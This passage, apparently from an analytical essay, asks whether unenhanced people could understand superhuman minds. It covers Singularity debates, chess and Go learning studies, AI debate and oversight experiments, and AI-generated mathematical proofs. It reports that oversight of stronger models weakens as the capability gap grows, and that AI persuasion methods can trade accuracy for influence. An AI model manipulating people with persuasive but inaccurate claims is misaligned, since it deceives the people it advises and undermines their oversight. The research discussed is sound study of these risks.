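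The insiders might not notice an explosion. If faster computers speed up their minds and their surroundings equally, life inside feels normal and the world outside seems to slow down. Hutter writes that outsiders would appear to them "slower (but not dumber)". The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point to Vinge at a conference in 1982. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to keep up with the progress himself and "it will be quite clear to me what's going on". Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for the same reason. A horizon's position depends on the observer, so different people would stop understanding events at different times.

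Hutter expects that outsiders would eventually see only noise, because an efficient society would compress its messages as far as possible, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random digits. But anyone with the right program can decompress a file. Outsiders could not eavesdrop on such a society, but its members might still be able to explain themselves if they wanted to. Hutter allows that they might slow down and give people information at "the maximal digestible rate". He thinks this would work only briefly, because the human brain has a limited capacity.

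If enhanced minds were only faster than ours, an unenhanced person with enough time could still understand everything they did. In the 1998 message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge discussed copies of human minds running on faster hardware. They would seem superhuman to the outside world, but he thought they "would not become much greater within themselves". An ordinary person could retrace one such mind's afternoon of work over several years, because its thoughts would still be human.

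Hutter also describes a case in which replaying events slowly would be enough for us to understand even minds better than ours. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are already fairly close to it, minds near the limit can differ from us mainly in speed and information. He doubts that we are that close, but says he cannot rule it out.

### Too deep to grasp

In his 1993 essay, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, no matter how much it was sped up. The goldfish comparison is the same argument applied to understanding. Both rest on the assumption that the gap between superintelligences and people would be roughly like the gap between people and animals.

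Hanson objected in 1998 that this argument puts every creature on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much higher up. He thought goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language, which lets them express and share an enormous range of claims. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. The best account of a superior mind might use concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think we could not develop them or have them explained to us.

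Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions. Restating Hanson's view, he added that a mind at the human level might understand higher levels only slowly and in a general way. Hanson had not claimed much more than that. People can understand the general nature of a surgeon's mind without being able to follow an operation, so Hanson could be right even if most of what superintelligences did remained obscure.

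In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove the depth version. He argues that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to any human. His example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of all hundred facts with their weights would be accurate, but a reader could hardly use it. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be more useful, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision.

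Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ messages of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every message without losing information. If an explanation must be shorter than the full record of how the machine decided, yet preserve everything relevant, some decisions may have no explanation. He similarly argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully represent a mind that has many more.

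The counting is correct, but by its standard people would understand nothing complicated. The Atlantic Ocean has far more possible states than a brain does, yet oceanographers understand its tides because they can ignore almost all of those states. Most good explanations leave out details that make little difference. Yampolskiy's proofs do not show how often a superintelligence's decisions would have short explanations that were accurate enough. In the mortgage example, it matters a great deal whether the two main facts determine the outcome of 95% of applications or 55%.

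His chess example shows what partial understanding could look like. A program might prove that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has three legal replies each time, a complete proof contains 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. Nobody can hold all of them in mind, but a player can check any line that looks doubtful. A single reason may also explain most of them, such as that the king cannot escape the corner. If there is no such reason and each line just happens to work, the player can learn that the sacrifice wins but not why. Experiments can test how much players actually learn from programs better than themselves.

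Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier to understanding any concept that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ measures how people compare with one another, and nobody has a way to assign a required IQ to an idea. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the normal curve that far, about one person in 10²³ would reach that level. Far fewer than 10²³ people have ever lived, so 250 is beyond the range in which the scale can compare them.

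His argument is stronger when he mentions limited memory and attention. Psychology experiments suggest that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Training can partly overcome this limit by fitting more into each item. A chess master, for example, sees a king behind its usual row of pawns as one item, while a beginner sees several pieces. But this takes years of practice, and some chains of reasoning may not divide neatly into such items.

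Step 3, the premise that unenhanced capacities stay fixed, is roughly true of brains but misleading about people. Nobody understood calculus in 1600, but teenagers with much the same brains now learn it at school. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, which he attributed to better ways of thinking and teaching. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted. He said he could imagine a singularity already happening simply because schools taught so badly. Unenhanced people can also use paper, computers and the help of colleagues, none of which changes their brains much.

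Even with better concepts and teaching, learning takes time. Suppose that superhuman minds produce a thousand important ideas, each of which a capable person could master in ten years. No idea is too deep for a human, but one person could master only four in a 40-year career. It would take 250 people to cover them all, and each would understand 0.4% of the ideas.

Hanson also argued that although an individual may be able to handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit. Even now, he wrote, "groups of people understand things that no one person does". Levy, a philosopher, develops a similar idea in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*. He argues that our success as a species depends on cumulative culture, in which people add to what others have learned, and that AIs relying on processing power alone are unlikely to outdo us intellectually. AIs with their own culture might,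 but he thinks even they would have reason to value human contributions, because groups reason better when their members differ.

That gives AIs a reason to keep people involved, and people could contribute usefully without understanding the whole. Groups also need more members to cover a growing stock of ideas, so Hanson's claim that humanity has no limit is too strong if the number of people stays fixed. Hanson did suggest that the individuals in a future society might be simpler than humans. A human would then be better able than the typical individual to understand the systems around them, but might still understand those systems poorly.

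### Whether any idea is closed to humans

The in-principle version is the stronger claim that superintelligences would know some things that no human could understand, even with unlimited time, perfect teaching and the help of every other human.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why human minds alone should be able to grasp everything. He proposed that we are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. The explanation could exist and be entirely natural, and a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

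Sullivan took the opposite view in 1998. He suggested that all undamaged human beings, and other sentient beings, have the "same area of comprehensibility". He imagined a superhuman mind to which every theorem we know is as obvious as the number line is to us. It could explore further theorems much faster than we could, but a person with enough time and interest could still follow it to each one. He compared the difference between us and such a mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, whereas a difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch.

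In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case that unenhanced people could understand the world. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues that if another mind seems to be beyond us, the difference must be in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

Both arguments draw on a result in the theory of computation. Alan Turing modelled his machine of 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and showed that a single such machine can carry out any calculation that any other can, given enough time and paper. Much simpler devices cannot do this. For example, a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets in an expression match if they may be nested to any depth. It is reasonable to think that goldfish are below some threshold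 of this kind and that humans with paper are above it.

But carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle showed this with his Chinese room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't know what the conversation is about. Searle was arguing against the idea that computers understand, but his example is as much a problem for the inference that people could understand every mind because they could carry out its calculations by hand. Sullivan and Deutsch also need the claim that a person who can follow every step can come to see why the steps work. That claim has held up well in science so far, but the theory of computation does not prove it.

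Even if Deutsch is right, "enough time" can be a very long time. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A person doing one calculation a second with a pencil would need more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of the brain's work. This is a worst case, because good explanations skip most of the steps, but it shows that universality guarantees little within a lifetime. Sullivan himself accepted that some ideas might have more parts than we can hold in memory at once.

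It is hard to see how anybody could settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. An unsolved problem, such as McGinn's example, doesn't prove that any are, because somebody may solve it next year. Proving that none are would require knowing what other minds could think of. Sullivan added to his thesis that he might never know if he was wrong. The in-principle version therefore remains possible but unsupported, and unenhanced people would be in much the same practical position if an idea merely took them a thousand years to learn.

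### From not understanding to relying on others

These objections barely weaken the speed version, though it does not require superhuman minds and has been true of most people for a long time. The depth version holds only in a weaker form. Unenhanced people could probably understand such a world in outline and study some parts of it closely, but each person would miss most of it and would often understand events too late to act on them. Step 4 is too strong if it means unenhanced people would understand nothing.

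Even under this weaker conclusion, people would need help if they had to act on matters they did not understand. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford questioned this in 1998. He expected most of humanity to take no part in the Singularity, and thought that a small group could move out of view while everyone else was barely aware of it. Those other people would have little need for anyone to explain the group's affairs. Vinge replied that the minds in that group would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind. People have always lived with natural forces they do not understand, and Vinge also suggested that they might take a superhuman mind for another such force rather than recognise it as an intelligence.

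According to Hutter, the effect on outsiders would depend on how the minds got their computing power. If they turned a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, outsiders could leave them alone and watch from a safe distance. If they used more and more matter, they would compete with people for resources. Step 5 clearly holds in the second case, although Hutter thought people's only option would probably be to flee, and that even this would not work for long. The argument that people must rely on others best fits worlds between these extremes, where unenhanced people still vote, work and choose medical treatment, but superhuman minds design the laws, jobs and medicines.

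Writers on the Singularity usually don't state the last step of this argument, that unenhanced people would have to rely on others to understand the world. Kurzweil says unenhanced people will be unable to keep up, but he proposes that they merge with machines. Vinge told Orban that the problem might be moot if people became smarter along the way. He found it unsettling that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest, though he hoped its members would be kinder than most past elites. Chislenko came closer to stating the last step. He thought research conglomerates might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system and so understand it better than anyone before them, while individuals fell behind. He did not say that individuals would have to trust the conglomerates.

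Yampolskiy quotes the clearest statement of the step, a passage by the writer David Weinberger about ordinary machine learning rather than the Singularity. Weinberger observed that a computer's model can predict much better than any model people can understand. He argued that if we use such a model, what we know depends on reasons we cannot follow, and he expected us to rely "ever more heavily on justifications that we simply cannot fathom". He thought this differed from a layperson's trust in a physicist because the machine's kind of justification is alien to human thought.

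Even on Weinberger's account, people can choose whether to rely on such models. They could instead refuse to use what they don't understand and accept worse results, or they could check the results without following the reasons. Hanson's point about groups also changes the conclusion, because if unenhanced people could understand the new world together, nobody would have to depend on superior minds, though each person would still have to depend on many other people.

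Knowing that somebody understands more is also not a good enough reason to follow them. In 1998 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that superintelligences would be better than he was at working out what is good, and that if they exterminated people, it would be for reasons those people would accept if they were smart enough. He later rejected this view, which assumes that a mind that understands more will also want what is right. None of the six steps supports that assumption.

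Step 6 also makes the unstated assumption that somebody does understand. Yampolskiy's own arguments cast doubt on this. He thinks an AI may not understand how it reaches a particular decision, and that a second AI asking for an explanation would face the same difficulty as a person. He also cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth that, on a strict definition, no agent can fully comprehend itself. If nobody understands how a system works, people can rely only on its record of good results. Patients have long done this with general anaesthetics, which doctors used for more than a century before anyone had a good idea of how they worked.

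## Experiments in learning from systems better than any human

Chess and Go programs have been better than human players for years. Players know from the results that these programs choose good moves, much as patients know that anaesthetics work. Because the games have fixed rules and clear scores, researchers can also test whether people can learn why the moves are good. Players who do should start to find such moves themselves.

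### AlphaZero's lessons for four grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

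For each position, AlphaZero's neural network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and a search procedure compares possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that the search preferred and several that it rejected. They looked for weights that made a weighted sum of the activations higher at each step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the others. They also kept as many weights as possible at zero, so that the sum would represent one idea instead of a mixture. For example, if the sum measured how active White's pieces are, the preferred continuation would make them more active than the rejected ones did. Nobody has to know in advance what to look for, but the resulting concepts have no names, and the researchers found them hard to label without oversimplifying.

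To check whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new, researchers ran 17,184 positions from its games and as many from grandmasters' games through its network, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games covered 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human play, but it doesn't show whether those patterns are worth learning.

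The researchers used two filters to select concepts. The first tested whether a concept was teachable, using as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that had to choose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if it could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

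Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. Many of the others were probably familiar already or applied to only one position, so the low survival rate doesn't mean they were all beyond human understanding. But the study can't show how many good ideas it discarded because they were hard to teach.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

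| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if he or she had solved 7 of 16.

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is thin. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because puzzle scores are whole numbers, and with eight gains, two losses and a net gain of eleven puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

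The study also describes no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with only about four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. A second group of grandmasters, shown equally surprising moves unrelated to the tested concepts, would have helped to test both explanations.

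In one of the puzzles, White's natural move is to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted a move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn weren't on h6.

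A person can follow that reason once somebody points it out. What this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, is harder to say, and the researchers concede that it isn't obvious. Even so, one grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster may have learned to use the concept, which is only part of understanding it, without anyone involved being able to put it into words.

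### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

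They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a superhuman program. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

They measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that made it differ from every earlier game in the collection. If two players repeat a known sequence for nine moves and then try something new, move 10 is the novel move. The earlier that move comes, the more novel the game.

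The quality of professional play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novel moves also began to come earlier in the game. Before then, a novel move scored on average about 0.6 percentage points less than other moves by the same player at the same stage. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 points per move simply add up, they are worth 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

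Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves without understanding the reasons for them. To test for this, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. They found it in moves 21 to 50, which are nearly always played in positions that no earlier game had reached. It also appeared in the first reply after an opponent left the program's recommended sequence, where a player who had only memorised that sequence would not know what to play.

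They also checked whether people had come up with the new moves themselves. They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records and dated them just before the machines arrived, so that a move copied from such a game would usually no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. They don't show whether players can explain their better moves or have only trained their intuition on better examples. The programs also became available to everybody at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar professionals without them. The study covers only the opening part of the game, although professional games often last more than 200 moves.

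The two studies are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the goldfish comparison, that people could learn nothing of what a superhuman mind knows. People did learn some of what these systems knew, and Go players did so without anyone extracting concepts for them.

### Choosing between answers with a machine's help

Unlike chess grandmasters and Go professionals, who spend their lives on one game, most people will have to judge a machine's answers on subjects they have never studied. In 2018 Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed to help them with debate, in which two copies of an AI model argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they instruct to argue for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

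Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave language models science-fiction stories that the human judges could not read. Judges who saw only a question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time with advice from a single model, and 88% with a debate between models. Readers of the stories had scored 89% on questions of this kind.

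The result is impressive, but the machines' only advantage was having the story's text. Any of the judges could have answered the questions by reading it. The judges also had software that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text, so they did not have to take every fact on trust. The trial shows more about how people cope with missing information than about how they cope with ideas too deep for them.

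Later trials on real-world topics produced smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim about it, with three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

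The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. Debate seems to have undone the harm from false beliefs without giving the judges much more knowledge.

When the researchers combined individual judges' verdicts by vote and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing beyond the effect of the debate itself. The gain from combining independent opinions gives some support to Hanson's claim that groups can understand things no individual does, but the discussion result does not.

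A person could also leave the judging to a weaker AI model. Carro and colleagues tried several, with mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Persuasion and lost practice

An adviser who knows more than a person can use that knowledge to mislead them. Khan and colleagues found that when they selected the most persuasive arguments, an AI judge became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. A persuasive speaker helps the judge when an equally persuasive opponent can reply, but outside experiments people usually consult only one machine.

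In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

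The AIs' advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This agrees with earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In the largest, the number of facts in a message mattered more than tailoring it to the reader, although studies disagree about how much tailoring helps.

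That is partly reassuring, because people ought to respond to facts. But they can't check twenty claims in the time it takes to read them. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group also found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. The experiments measured changes of opinion, so they don't show whether people ended up closer to the truth.

Explanations can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. In a 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission questions. Adding explanations, which are supposed to help people spot bad answers, made them more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

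Debate trials may even make judging look easier than it is. The single adviser in these trials is wrong half the time, so a sensible judge stays alert. But someone who checks a good assistant a hundred times may find only two or three mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) considers judges in this situation, who know that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that giving them useful help is far from trivial.

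People may also lose the ability to check a system's answers. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues tested this in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better while practising, but once they had to work alone, they scored about 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor. A second version of the tutor, designed to support learning instead of giving answers, largely avoided this harm.

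AI help need not have this effect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by under 2% with no hints. The gains from ChatGPT's hints and the human tutors' hints did not differ significantly.

The most likely explanation for the difference is how much thinking the learners still had to do. The grandmasters had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's, while a student with an unrestricted chatbot could ask for the answer straight away. Someone who wanted to keep understanding a world full of superhuman advice would probably have to turn some of it down, at least until they had tried the problem themselves. That takes time, and according to the speed version of the argument, people will not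 have enough of it.

### Larger gaps and untidier subjects

AlphaZero plays far better than any grandmaster, but world champions are still well placed to learn from it. Schut and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development", which refers to the tasks a learner can manage only with help. They recruited champions because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn what lies just beyond it. A club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. If so, most people would have to take such ideas on trust from a few human experts.

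Some evidence suggests that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues studied four games, including debate, in which weaker AI models oversaw stronger ones. At any given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the stronger model improved. At a gap of 400 rating points, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% in the other three games. Human overseers might do better or worse than these models, and a superintelligence could be ahead of people by much more than 400 points.

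In all these trials, someone already had the answers. Khan and colleagues knew what happened in the stories, and AlphaZero's moves served as the answer key for the puzzles, so researchers could tell that grandmasters improved and that a single adviser did not help. There might be no answer key for a superintelligence's economic policy. The results could take decades, other events would affect them, and people would disagree about which results were good. A bad adviser, or a student who had learned the wrong lesson, could go undetected for a long time.

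Chess and Go also stay the same while people study them. Professionals in 2021 played by much the same rules as those in 1950, so a lesson from AlphaGo was still useful years later. In a world that superhuman minds kept changing, a lesson might be out of date by the time anyone learned it.

Researchers could make the chess result more informative, at little expense, by teaching the same AlphaZero concepts to players rated 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 as well as to champions, with a control group at each level. If weaker players only needed more time to learn the concepts, larger gaps in ability would seem less worrying. If players a few hundred points below the champions couldn't learn them at all, the goldfish comparison would have some experimental support, at least in chess.

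## Mathematics and software that people use without understanding

Mathematicians and programmers already use results that they can't fully follow, and some mathematicians have done so since the 1970s. Perhaps nobody has taken the time to understand the result yet, or perhaps a group could understand it together but one person couldn't. Or perhaps no group of people could ever understand it. The strongest version of the argument about unenhanced people depends on this last possibility.

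### Two long proofs from before modern AI

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then confirmed that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

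The computer's part of the four-color theorem's proof took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could read through it. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko claimed that accepting the theorem changed what counts as a proof. Until then, mathematicians had been able to survey a proof, meaning read it in full and check it. Now they relied on evidence that a machine and its program worked, which made their knowledge partly experimental, like physics. He imagined Martians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

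Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that people survey an argument to check whether it is a proof, but that this isn't what makes it one. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking and did not change the concept of proof. Either way, mathematicians now believed a theorem partly because they trusted a computer.

MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* describes a 2005 formal verification in which a general-purpose proof checker went through the whole argument, so accepting the theorem no longer required trusting Appel and Haken's own program. Each step is simple enough for a person to check, so a large enough team could in principle divide up the work. But the team might finish without finding any single reason why four colours are enough.

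The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was too long for one person, even though mathematicians wrote it without a computer. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into three broad families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reports that some people think it is closer to 10,000.

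*Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) treats the classification as possibly the first case of "big mathematics" and studies the roles of trust and consensus in it. Specialists declared the classification complete in 1983, but the proof had a gap that took a further 1,221 pages to close in 2004, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. For at least 21 years, mathematicians could use a theorem that nobody had completely proved.

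In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, announced that its agents had turned the original proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to take another route. According to Huxiu, two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, worked on the repair, which built on Solomon's 1976 theory.

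If the company's account is right, the experts' consensus was correct about the theorem but wrong about part of its proof. People who knew the subject could still understand the problem once someone had found it. Mathematicians have also worked to make the proof easier to learn. Four of them wrote a 350-page overview, and Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem* describes a project to rewrite the whole proof.

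### AI-written proofs since September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* gives OpenAI's account that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

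They were less sure it was the result they had wanted. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that infinite speed is possible with no outside force. That claim is still unsettled, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they have yet to release.

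In October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the manuscripts took about three hours of computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

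None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed the state of the collection in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think the rest will fail, but many had not yet undergone the checks he recommends.

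Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another of the seven prize problems. Five outside physicists spent two weeks on the proof and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not published.

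The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

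A day later, the communities that maintain the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had tested it by then, but hardly anyone could have explained how it worked.

### What a machine-checked proof requires people to trust

Mathematicians turned to proof checkers partly because human referees could not fully check some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and were "99%" sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then led an effort to write it out as a formal proof. That took about 20 work-years, he recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem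 Prover* (2026).

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that formalizing proofs in Lean is slow because human proofs skip obvious steps, which Lean requires. AI now does most of this work. Readers of a formalized proof no longer have to trust whoever found it, human or machine, but they still have to trust several other things.

One is the formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it, so somebody would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

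The definitions behind the statement matter as much. Alpöge used the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted that statement before he announced his proof. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

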